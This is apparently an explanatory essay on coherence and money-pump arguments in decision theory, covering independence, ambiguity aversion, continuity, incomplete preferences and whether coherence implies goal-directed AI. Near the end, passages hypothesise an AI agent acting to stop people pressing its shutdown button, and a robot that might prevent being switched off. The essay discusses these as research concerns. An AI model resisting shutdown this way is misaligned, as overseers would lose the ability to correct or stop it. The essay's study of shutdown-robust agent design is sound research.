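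Ihor answered that the two agents differ when gains and losses are fixed amounts that don't compound. In that case the theory recommends maximising expected money, while the logarithmic agent remains cautious. An agent's ranking of A and B could then depend on whether the rest of the package compounds, which would violate independence. The same critic replied that a logarithmic agent is nearly risk-neutral about bets that are small compared with its wealth, and that being risk-neutral about large bets exposes an agent to ruin, which would stop its wealth from growing. Another critic doubted that the theory can compare compounding gambles with non-compounding ones, since it evaluates them with different functions. If it can't, it violates completeness.

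The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Even if the theory violates independence in some cases, it doesn't support Allais's preferences, which concern single choices with nothing to compound. Ihor defends those preferences separately, saying that people can take more risk when the rest of the package provides a safety net. But a commenter pointed out that people in Allais's problem do the opposite, taking the safe option when the shared 89% chance pays $1 million and the risky one when it pays nothing.

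Thornley's alternative explanation is that winning nothing after turning down a certain million might be especially disappointing. If so, it is a different outcome from merely winning nothing, and the choices don't violate independence. One commenter proposed a test in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns the result. Thornley didn't know of any such study. Another commenter said they would still make the choices Allais described.

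The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether AI agents that follow the axiom would come to control more resources in a free market than those that don't. This question bears more directly on the prediction about capable agents. One reply was that it depends on how we measure success, because whatever we measure, such as expected resources, the agents that maximise it will do well. In the repeated coin bet, those who stake everything have the highest average wealth, but almost all of those who stake a quarter are richer than them.

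### Preferring known odds

Daniel Ellsberg described another common violation in 1961. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you guess the colour of a ball drawn from the urn you choose. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. If they thought red was less likely than 50% in the second urn, they should prefer that urn when betting on black, so no single probability explains their choices. Decision theorists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*.

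Ihor argues that ambiguity slows growth. He gives the growth rate of a repeated bet as p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f), where p is the chance of winning and f is the fraction of wealth staked. He says this is concave in p, so averaging over the possible urns gives less growth than an urn with the average proportion. But for a fixed stake the formula is linear in p, so the two growth rates are equal. Ihor also observes, correctly, that people who don't know p can't choose the ideal stake. This shows that information is useful, but it doesn't show that the unknown urn is worse than one whose known proportion matches their best guess.

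Ellsberg claimed that people with these preferences needn't throw away utility by choosing dominated strategies. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that they do. Their proof doesn't need any theory of how the agent represents unknown odds. It begins with what happens if you learn whether the two balls have the same colour:

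- *The colours match.* A bet on red from the known urn now wins exactly when a bet on red from the unknown urn wins, and likewise for black. You have no reason to prefer the known urn.
- *The colours differ.* Red from the known urn now wins exactly when *black* from the unknown urn wins, and black from the known urn wins exactly when red from the unknown urn does. If you like red from the known urn no more than black from the known urn, you like it no more than red from the unknown urn. If you like it more, then you also like black from the unknown urn more than black from the known urn.

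So for at least one colour, your preference for the known urn will disappear or reverse whatever you learn. Suppose that colour is red, and you have a ticket for red from the known urn that pays a penny less than usual. The exploiter offers to leave you alone for one more penny. If you refuse, he will tell you whether the balls match and then offer to swap your ticket for a full-value ticket on red from the unknown urn. You foresee that you would accept whatever he told you, since you would no longer prefer the known urn enough to give up a penny. But at the moment you would rather lose two pennies than end up with the unknown urn, so you pay. You have paid to avoid free information, even though you could have kept your original ticket by refusing both offers.

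Elga and Gustafsson assume that preferences are complete and transitive, and that what you have ruled out no longer affects how you compare bets. They also need the small-cost assumption. Someone who uses ambiguity only to break ties avoids the pump, but behaves just as some expected-utility maximiser would. The result improves on earlier ones, some of which applied only to agents without foresight or to particular theories of ambiguity. But a resolute agent could still decide at the outset to keep its ticket whatever it heard, so this pump is no more effective than the previous one against agents who stick to a plan.

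They add in a footnote that a complete argument would have to show that suitable agents without this preference aren't exploitable. That is harder than it sounds, because even an expected-utility maximiser can face a sure loss if its probabilities are finitely additive.

### Continuity

The last axiom, continuity, needs a weaker kind of argument. It says that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse. Given the other axioms, an agent can break continuity in only two ways. A *pessimist* prefers B to every mixture, however likely A is. Someone who likes two candy bars more than one, but wouldn't accept the slightest risk of sudden death to get the second, is a pessimist. An *optimist* prefers every mixture to B, however unlikely A is, like someone who would give up a comfortable life for any chance at all of heaven. There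 is no third way because if one mixture were exactly as good as B, independence would make mixtures with slightly more A better than B and those with slightly less A worse, so continuity would hold.

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes how to exploit both types by shrinking the probability while keeping the price fixed. Suppose the pessimist would give up a penny to have two candy bars instead of one. She also prefers one bar to two bars with any risk of death, so she will pay a penny to remove that risk from the two bars, however small it is. The optimist will pay a fixed amount for any chance of A, however small. In either case the exploiter collects the money and almost never has to give up anything that matters.

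Paying isn't a dominated strategy here, so Gustafsson relies on a principle that forbids paying a fixed amount when you are arbitrarily likely to get nothing for it. He concedes that this principle may be less compelling than the ban on ordinary exploitation. The optimist's choice could be defended if A is infinitely valuable to him, but then he should be willing to pay any finite amount for the tiniest chance of A, which Gustafsson calls fanatical.

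A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* found continuity harder to accept than independence, because it requires that, at some probability, you wouldn't care whether you took a gamble between a broken arm and a million dollars. If we drop continuity and keep the other axioms, we can describe the pessimist with two numbers for each option. She compares the chances of death first, and compares the expected value of the candy only if those chances are exactly equal, which in practice they almost never are. Walking to the shop for a second candy bar carries some risk of being hit by a car, so she would stay at home unless staying there were even slightly more dangerous. An agent like this spends nearly all its effort on its highest priority, and its other preferences hardly ever affect what it does.

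## Agents that cannot rank every pair of options

Ruth and the other agents in the last section could always rank two lotteries or call them equally good, as the completeness axiom requires. Anyone making the coherence argument has to give a reason to think that capable agents will satisfy this axiom. Having to pick one of two options isn't enough, because people can pick an option without preferring it or considering the two equally good.

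### Ties and gaps

Suppose someone offers Nora one of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills. She doesn't prefer either pot, but if we add a dollar to one, she prefers that one. Now suppose she can have a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album. Again she doesn't prefer either, but adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make her prefer it. Thornley uses these examples to distinguish two ways of lacking a preference. Nora is indifferent between the pots, because she likes each at least as much as the other. She has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, because she doesn't like either at least as much as the other.

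We need the extra dollar to tell a gap from a tie. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that if an agent satisfied all the axioms and we relabelled its ties as gaps, it would be no easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that a gap must remain after some small worsening of at least one option. He also assumes that if a gap remains after some worsening of one option, it remains after some worsening of the other.

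The test assumes that Nora's preferences are transitive. She could be indifferent between the egg and the album, and also between the album and the egg with a dollar, just as the coffee drinker was indifferent between neighbouring numbers of sugar lumps. Her preferences would then violate transitivity rather than completeness. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the tests need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

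An agent violates completeness if it compares the egg with the album and still has no ranking. An agent can satisfy completeness without having considered every possible pair. Gustafsson compares preferences to a calculator, which can work out any sum you enter without storing every answer.

### Several utility functions at once

No single utility function describes Nora's preferences. If we treat her gaps as ties, the album must have the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar. But she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

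We can describe preferences like hers with more than one utility function. Thornley gives an example in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 post by John Wentworth and David Lorell. Someone cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. One utility function gives love a weight of 0.4 and money a weight of 0.6, and the other reverses the weights.

| Career | Love | Money | Utility if money matters more | Utility if love matters more |
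|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountant with a raise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

This person prefers one career to another if it scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one. They prefer accountancy with a raise to accountancy without one, but can't rank either against music. If a larger raise put the accountant's money score above 15, accountancy would score higher than music on both functions, and they would prefer it.

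The same rule works for gambles if we compare expected utilities. A 90% chance of becoming a musician and a 10% chance of becoming an accountant with a raise scores 4.26 on the first function and 5.84 on the second. Becoming an accountant for certain scores 6 and 4. The two functions rank the options differently, so there is a gap here too.

In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, an agent that satisfies independence but not completeness still has a utility function that agrees with every preference it does have. The function also ranks pairs that the agent can't rank, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions instead of one. If an agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set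 of utility functions such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's on *every* function in the set. If the preferences are also complete, the set reduces to a single function, apart from the choice of scale.

### A loss that nothing forces

The simplest money pump for gaps, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, has two steps. Nora starts with the egg and knows what offers are coming:

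- **She keeps the egg.** The dealing ends.
- **She swaps the egg for the album.** She then chooses again:
  - She keeps the album.
  - She swaps it for the egg, minus a dollar.

She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she might make the first swap. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so she might make the second. If she makes both, she has followed a dominated strategy, because she could have kept the egg and the dollar.

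But Nora could refuse either swap without giving up anything she prefers, whereas in the pumps for cyclic preferences and for independence, the agent preferred to pay. The scheme is also a poor one for the exploiter, who may end up with an egg instead of an album.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley argues that agents with gaps can avoid every such loss by never taking an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Nora can still swap the egg for the album. But she has then turned down the egg, so she won't take the egg minus a dollar, and she keeps the album.

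Thornley proves that this defence never makes Nora act against her preferences, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what trades she will be offered, and she can use backward induction. It would be a poor defence if it did make her act against them, as resolute choice did when it required Ruth to forgo a million dollars.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Nora has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. She foresaw this choice, so B and C can't both be worse than A, or she would have taken A. Suppose B is worse than A, so the policy requires her to take C. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers B to C. But she also prefers A to B, so by transitivity she prefers A to C. Then B and C are both worse than A, which we have just ruled out.

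The argument extends to longer sequences of choices. Anything the policy forbids is worse than something Nora turned down. If she preferred a forbidden option to a permitted one, the permitted one would also be worse than something she turned down, so the policy would have forbidden it too. The policy therefore affects only choices between options she doesn't rank.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

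Gustafsson considers a similar defence and rejects it. When Nora holds the album and can swap it for the egg minus a dollar, she can no longer get the egg without losing a dollar, so her earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. By decision-tree separability, only the options still open to her should affect her choice, and she prefers neither to the other. So neither choice is irrational at this point.

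Gustafsson thinks the first swap is the mistake. It might leave Nora with something worse than the egg, and it can't get her anything she prefers to the egg. If she ended up with the egg minus a dollar, she would regret giving up the egg, not the album. He concludes that it is irrational to give up an option if doing so could lead to a slightly worse version of it and couldn't lead to anything better. A cautious Nora therefore keeps the egg, even if she is sure that she would have stopped at the album, because Gustafsson thinks that what she would do later can't affect whether her present choice is rational.

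Caution stops Chang's pump but exposes Nora to another, the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose her gap is wide enough to survive a difference of two dollars. She again starts with the egg, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts an offer:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: swap the egg for the album minus $1 | Album − $1 | Egg | Either |
| Third: swap the egg for the album | Album | Egg, or album − $1 | Accept |
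| Second: pay $2 to keep the egg | Egg − $2 | Album | Either |
| First: pay $1 to keep the egg | Egg − $1 | Egg − $2, or album | Accept |

At the third offer, refusing might leave her with the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album. So she would accept. At the first offer, refusing might lead her to pay two dollars instead of one, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus a dollar. So she pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. As in the Upfront Money Pump, the argument works even if she doesn't trust her own rationality after a mistake.

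The argument depends on separability at the fourth offer. Suppose Nora follows Thornley's policy. If she has just turned down the album, she won't accept the album minus a dollar, so she will keep the egg. She can then safely refuse the third offer. She also won't pay two dollars after refusing to pay one. She can therefore refuse the first offer, knowing that she will end up with the egg or the album without paying for it.

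Whether gaps are irrational therefore depends on whether an agent may use the past to choose between options it cannot rank. Separability, a plausible principle, forbids this, but it is easier to give up here than in Ruth's case, because Ruth had to pass up something she preferred at the moment of choosing and Nora never does. The argument for completeness is weaker still as a way to predict how capable agents will behave, since an agent could avoid losses by adopting the policy without giving up anything it prefers. The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023).

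### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth proposed a different way for an agent with gaps in its preferences to avoid losses. He describes an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. If the agent has only one of these two toppings, it won't swap it for the other.

We could number the options in the order plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both. This numbering would fit every preference the agent has, but it would also put mushroom above pepperoni, a ranking the agent doesn't make. Wentworth thinks it is more accurate to treat the agent as a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each can veto any swap it considers worse, so the committee won't swap one topping for the other but will swap either for a pizza with both.

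If the set of options is finite and the preferences contain no cycles, we can find a committee whose members each have a utility function, such that the agent prefers B to A exactly when every member does. The *order dimension* of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders make a deal only if none of them loses by it, and they don't spontaneously give their wealth to one another. How the market as a whole behaves at given prices depends on who holds the wealth, which depends on what happened earlier. An observer who sees only the prices may therefore find no utility function that fits the market's behaviour. Wentworth handles this by treating each distribution of wealth as a separate state and giving the market no preference between these states.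 He also hypothesises that human behaviour may look more like a committee's than a single maximiser's.

Nora's committee swaps only for something it strictly prefers, and this rule protects it from Chang's pump. It would never give up the egg for the album, so nobody could charge Nora to get the egg back. But the rule fails when the second swap would gain her money. Suppose Nora can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg *plus* a dollar. The member that favours the egg vetoes the first swap, so Nora ends up with only the egg when she could have had the egg and a dollar. She has followed a dominated strategy, even though nobody has taken anything from her.

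### Trading away the vetoes

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind about whether such agents are stable. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that committee members would do better to give up some of their vetoes. In its example, John and David share a pizza. John assigns a utility of 3 to pepperoni, 2 to mushroom and 1 to anchovy. David assigns 3 to anchovy, 2 to pepperoni and 1 to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better or worse than the other two.

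To see how they can gain, suppose they eat together on 80 evenings. On 20 of them they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy for it, which John vetoes. On the other 60 they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, which David vetoes. They could sign a contract before any offers arrive:

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total utility | David's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
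| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 180 |
| John gives up his, David has a 1/3 chance of giving up his | 0 | 60 | 20 | 120 | 220 |

David loses if both give up their vetoes, because he gets much less anchovy. The randomised contract in the last row solves this. They draw a random number once, when they sign, and the row gives the averages. They expect as much anchovy as before, and the 20 mushroom pizzas become 20 pepperoni pizzas, which both prefer.

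Wentworth and Lorell generalise the trick to any agent that prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. The agent gives itself some chance of coming to prefer C to A, and some chance of coming to prefer B to C. If it sets the two chances so that it ends up with C as often as before, the only change is that it sometimes gets B instead of A. An agent with no such trio of options can treat its remaining gaps as ties, so a utility function fits its preferences. They therefore claim that an agent with gaps like Nora's has a reason to rewrite its preferences until it maximises utility. They also ask economists who deny that markets have a utility function why nobody is getting rich by arranging contracts like this, if traders could gain from them.

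One answer is that such contracts may be expensive or hard to agree on. A commenter cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, they can't always reach a deal that would benefit both. Another points out that some changes are irreversible. If one step in the exchange is John's death, nobody can offer him the next. The post itself acknowledges that John and David need similar beliefs about which offers are coming, and that they are oddly farsighted when signing the contract but shortsighted when trading.

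### An agent that looks ahead

Thornley's reply focuses on the shortsightedness of vetoing each swap separately. He proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences could instead follow the *Caprice Rule*, which compares whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out any sequence if another available one leads to a result that is at least as good on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the rest.

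An agent that follows this rule can't lose in either of Nora's two-step examples. When she can trade her way to the egg plus a dollar, the rule forbids her to stop at the egg. She takes the album and either keeps it or trades it for the egg and the dollar. A randomised contract would add nothing, because the rule already prevents the waste the contract was meant to remove.

An agent that can't see the second offer will sometimes keep the egg and miss the dollar. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent doesn't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. The argument for contracts therefore requires someone farsighted, such as a designer, or a process such as evolution or machine learning, to set the preferences of an agent that will be shortsighted later. Thornley accepts that completing the preferences may help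 in that setting, but this is not the traditional coherence argument, in which the agent itself notices its losses and changes its preferences.

Even a farsighted designer may gain nothing by completing Nora's preferences. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, Nora can get the egg plus a dollar only if she first chooses the album. In the other, she can get the album plus a dollar only if she first chooses the egg. She can't see the later offer when she first chooses, so whichever one the designer tells her to choose, she has a 50% chance of missing the dollar. Completing her preferences helps only if some offers are more likely than others.

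### When the offers are uncertain

Wentworth answered that real agents can look ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees leave out this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, if Nora takes the album, someone will later offer her the egg plus a dollar for it. Thornley replied that she can work out what she would do if the offer came, and then compare the egg with a gamble between the album and the egg plus a dollar. She takes whichever she prefers, or either one if she has no preference.

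Another commenter thought this was too permissive. If Nora takes the album and accepts any later offer, she ends up either with the egg plus a dollar, which is better than the egg, or with the album, which isn't worse. Shouldn't she therefore always take the album? But the album is worse than the egg in some respects she cares about, so keeping the egg isn't a dominated strategy. Thornley also shows that the commenter's principle would lead to cyclic preferences. Under it, Nora would have to prefer:

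- the album to a coin flip between the album minus a dollar and the egg plus a dollar;
- that coin flip to the egg;
- the egg to a coin flip between the egg minus a dollar and the album plus a dollar;
- and that coin flip to the album.

In each comparison, Nora prefers the first option's outcome if the coin lands one way and has no preference between the outcomes if it lands the other way. A principle that gives cyclic preferences to an agent who had only harmless gaps can't be a requirement of coherence.

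This doesn't settle how she should judge every gamble. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left-hand box. However the coin landed, she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so one principle allows her to take the right-hand box. But each box is equally likely to hold the egg or the album, and the left-hand box also holds a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she is rationally required to prefer the left-hand box. If we describe Nora by a set of utility functions, she prefers the left-hand box, because its expected utility is higher on every function.

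### A general proof of safety

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) shows formally that the defence extends beyond small examples. Petersen distinguishes an agent that can't be forced into a sure loss from one that never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Nora's committee meets only the first, weaker standard, because it misses the extra dollar.

Petersen's rule builds on one that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent first removes every option that is worse than another. It then removes any option that it considers exactly as good as one it has removed. For example, if it prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and can't rank A against C, it removes both B and C. The rule works without full transitivity, as long as the agent has no cycle in which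 it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next.

Petersen applies this to plans and adds a tie-breaker. At each point, among the plans it currently finds acceptable, the agent avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. In a finite tree with no uncertainty, an agent that follows this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another it could have chosen. The result also holds with uncertain events, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. That restriction is unnecessary if the agent uses a suitable form of backward induction.

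These proofs don't contradict Gustafsson, because their tie-breaker refers to options the agent can no longer reach, which separability forbids. The proofs show that an agent willing to break ties in this way can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated strategies, so avoiding dominated strategies doesn't imply completeness.

### Does the policy fill in the gaps?

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suspected that the policy still completes an agent's preferences, only more slowly. Each time the agent chooses between options it cannot rank, the policy restricts what it can do next. After enough choices, the agent might behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

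An agent's earlier choice can settle some comparisons between options she couldn't rank, while leaving others open. Suppose Nora turns down the egg plus a dollar and takes the album, thinking that no more offers will come. Someone then offers her the plain egg for the album. The plain egg is worse than something she turned down, so she has to refuse, as if she preferred the album to it. But if offered the egg plus two dollars, she could still either accept it or keep the album.

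Petersen calls this process "trammelling" and argues that it doesn't occur when the agent knows the tree, or has beliefs about all the forms it might take. A mule that can't rank hay against water may set off towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but its walk doesn't reveal a preference because it could equally have set off towards the water. Wentworth objects that the agent's preferences are still completed, only at the beginning. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences, and for some purposes how it acts is what matters.

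His example is why this debate attracted AI safety researchers. Thornley has proposed building AI agents with a preferential gap between outcomes in which someone presses their shutdown button and outcomes in which nobody does. Such an agent could refuse to give anything up to change the chance that someone presses the button. Wentworth worries that it would instead pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then act to prevent anyone from pressing it.

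Thornley points out that an agent with gaps in its preferences can refuse to pay to move probability between A and B, and also refuse to pay to move it between A and a slightly better version of B. A maximiser can't do both, because if it were indifferent between A and B, it would pay a small enough amount for the better version. The policy permits the agent to refuse but doesn't require it to. An agent that can't rank A against B may also pay a dollar to get B, since B minus a dollar isn't worse than A. Thornley's proposal therefore needs more than the policy to make the agent leave the button alone.

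Petersen proves limits on trammelling for agents that face options they hadn't foreseen. If a decision tree turns out to be longer than the agent thought but contains no new outcomes, the agent's choices remain as open as before. If new outcomes appear, some choices stay open permanently. To count them, Petersen divides the outcomes into classes so that the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

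But ordinary gaps in preference don't divide outcomes into such separate classes. Nora can't rank the egg against the album, but she would surely take the egg plus a million dollars over the album. The egg plus the money is comparable with both, so all three would have to be in one class, even though she can't rank the egg against the album. The count therefore doesn't apply to her. A narrower result still holds. If she can't rank the available options against each other, and there is no outcome she prefers to any of them, the policy lets her choose freely among them. Her past choices may therefore settle many comparisons between middling options without settling those between the best ones.

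An agent might also fill in its gaps deliberately. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences. If you prefer tea to coffee, a change that made you choose coffee would be bad by your present standards. But Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap may have no such reason. If Nora came to prefer the egg to the album, she would choose the egg, which isn't worse than the album by her present standards. The policy removes the pressure to complete her preferences but gives her no reason to keep them incomplete.

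It can also be hard to tell from the trades she makes whether she has completed her preferences. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, swaps the album back for the egg, and then refuses to trade the egg for the album plus a dollar. Thornley says these choices fit the Caprice Rule but not complete preferences. A commenter replied that someone who liked the egg best could have made the same choices, since the first two swaps return her to the egg at no loss. That seems right for a single sequence of trades. To tell the two agents apart, we would have to know how they would respond to other offers, such as a chance to stop trading while they hold the album.

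## The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

We couldn't tell from a single sequence of trades whether Nora had completed her preferences. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah describes a more general version of this problem. If we can choose a utility function after seeing what an agent does, we can describe any agent as an expected-utility maximiser.

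Suppose we know an agent's *policy*, meaning what it would do after every possible history of the world. For any history h and action a, let U(h, a) be 1 if the agent would take a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can score more. (If an agent could prolong its existence by departing from the policy once, we also have to give it 0 for every step after the departure. Otherwise it might give up one point to gain many more.) More simply, we can give the highest utility to whatever history actually occurs and less to every other history.

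Shah gives the example of a robot that just twitches. It maximises a utility function perfectly, because we wrote the function to fit its twitches. But it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, and it would let people switch it off, which a robot with that aim might prevent. Shah concludes that coherence doesn't imply *goal-directed* behaviour, by which he means roughly what we would intuitively recognise as working towards some result.

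The objection works because the expected-utility theorem doesn't restrict what can count as an outcome. Most of its axioms are about lotteries, so if nothing is uncertain and the outcomes are whole histories, they require little more than a transitive ranking. We can always write such a ranking with the actual history at the top.

### A trip to Paris

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up back where she started, but with less money, like the candidate who paid the dean $60 to get back her original contract. But nobody would say the airline exploited her. She wanted to spend time in Paris, and being at home after a visit is a different outcome from never having left.

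The candidate could defend herself in the same way. Perhaps she prefers having contract A after three swaps to having it after none, and thinks the difference is worth $60. If so, she is no worse off by her own preferences. A money pump can't show that an agent chose a dominated strategy if the agent is free to value the trades themselves.

Gustafsson answers that we can treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. He relied on this restriction when he said it would be irrational for Ruth to care about keeping to a plan for its own sake. It could be rational to prefer an outcome because it includes a visit to Paris, but presumably not because it includes having swapped a contract three times.

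Someone then has to decide which concerns are rational. Ruth's possible disappointment at winning nothing, for example, excuses her choices only if it counts as part of the outcome. The restriction also gives up part of what made dominance an appealing standard, because dominance judged agents only by their own concerns. And it does little to support the prediction about capable agents, since if a machine cares about performing an exact sequence of twitches, calling this irrational won't change what it does.

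### Coherence relative to an agent's actual aims

Grace replies that an observer's invented utility function may have nothing to do with what the agent wants. Suppose an assistant program buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades you to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You are now paying $6 a week for less than you had at $5. If the program wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, but weighs these two aims differently each time it compares offers, then it is wasting something it wants and has a reason to change. This is so even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, or that it likes agreeing to things.

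Grace uses an example of two parked cars, with a couple in each, to show that such internal facts can matter. One couple is happy to sit there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other drive. The cars behave the same way for now, but we expect the second one to leave once the couple settles the argument.

Coherence can therefore make some kinds of behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. Grace describes three ways this could happen: an agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may correct them, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She expects reform to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. If it was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a price such as twelve rather than start wanting some elaborate sequence of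 purchases. It will then waste less effort working against itself, so it will probably look more goal-directed.

This argument doesn't apply to every odd preference. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't in conflict with itself. Grace also doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

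### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a later summary of the argument, lists conditions for an agent to reform its incoherent preferences. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, risk losing enough to make fixing it a priority, and be able to change its preferences. It must also respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, and it isn't obvious that it would.

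Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She will trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, so she loses a dollar through trades she had no objection to. She could take the loss as a reason to make her exchange rates consistent, but she could just as well conclude that losing a dollar doesn't matter, since it is equivalent to two trades she considers fair. The dean's candidate is in a similar position. She dislikes losing $60, but she liked each of the swaps that led to the loss, and it is unclear why she should trust her dislike of the total more than her liking for each swap.

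In a footnote, Grace says it isn't clear to her that an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, although she guesses that such creatures often do. One plausible explanation is that people are surer that they want more money than they are about any particular swap. If so, the pressure to reform comes from that firm preference, and an agent without one might feel no pressure. The other two routes don't depend on the agent wanting to reform, since a designer can correct a wasteful program and a rival can outspend it.

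Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raises a different problem in a comment on Grace's post. Her reply depends on preferences inside the agent, but she doesn't say how to identify them, and in a footnote she falls back on the agent's tendency to produce certain outcomes. Ngo compares utility to "health points" in a computer game. Health points obviously have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but nobody knows what they would correspond to in a human body. Another commenter replies that such theorems would be very useful if doctors could use them to decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agrees, but says they wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver.

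Watching the agent for longer doesn't solve this problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that we can't work out what an agent wants from its behaviour unless we make assumptions about its goals or how it plans. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. The paper observes that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. We can therefore apply Grace's distinction to people, but we have less reason to trust the same assumptions when the agent is a machine.

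### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell avoid looking inside the agent by specifying in advance what its utility function must be about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), they argue that coherence concerns "utility over some specific stuff", not utility over anything. Their theorem covers only utility functions over the state of the world at some final time.

Consider a world with three states, A, B and C. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the result of each action is certain. At every step it can move to any state or stay where it is. The process ends after a fixed number of steps, and only the final state has any value, written v(A), v(B) or v(C). A policy is optimal if it reaches the best available final state from every starting point.

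Now take the policy of always staying put:

- *Starting from A.* The agent ends in A, although it could have reached B or C. This is optimal only if v(A) is at least as high as v(B) and v(C).
- *Starting from B.* The agent ends in B, so v(B) must be at least as high as v(A) and v(C).
- *Starting from C.* The agent ends in C, so v(C) must be at least as high as v(A) and v(B).

All three conditions hold only if v(A) = v(B) = v(C). Staying put can therefore be optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between the final states, and every policy is optimal for such an agent.

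Some policies allow the values to differ. Suppose the agent stays in A and B but moves from C to A. It chooses A over B when it is in A, and B over A when it is in B, so those two must have the same value, but C can be worse. Values of 1 for A and B and 0 for C fit this policy.

The general theorem also covers worlds in which the agent can't reach every state at every step. We start with the values of the final states and work backwards. The value of a state S at time t is the highest value the agent can reach at the next step:

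V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), where S′ ranges over the states reachable from S.

If a policy chooses X over Y from one state and Y over X from another at the same step, it can be optimal only if X and Y have equal values at that step. The final states that the agent reaches from X and Y must then have equal values too. If such contradictory choices link all the final states in a chain, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. Otherwise, it is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal.

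The theorem doesn't involve an exploiter or a series of trades. Wentworth and Lorell add that it also holds approximately. If staying put gets within a small amount ε of the best possible result from every starting point, the values of A, B and C can't differ by more than ε. But we need to know the whole policy. If we only see the agent start in A and stay there, A may just be its favourite state.

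### The same test for stored values

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* applies this idea to an agent that stores an estimate of how good each position is. In its example, a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number scores. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is a multiple of 5, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1.

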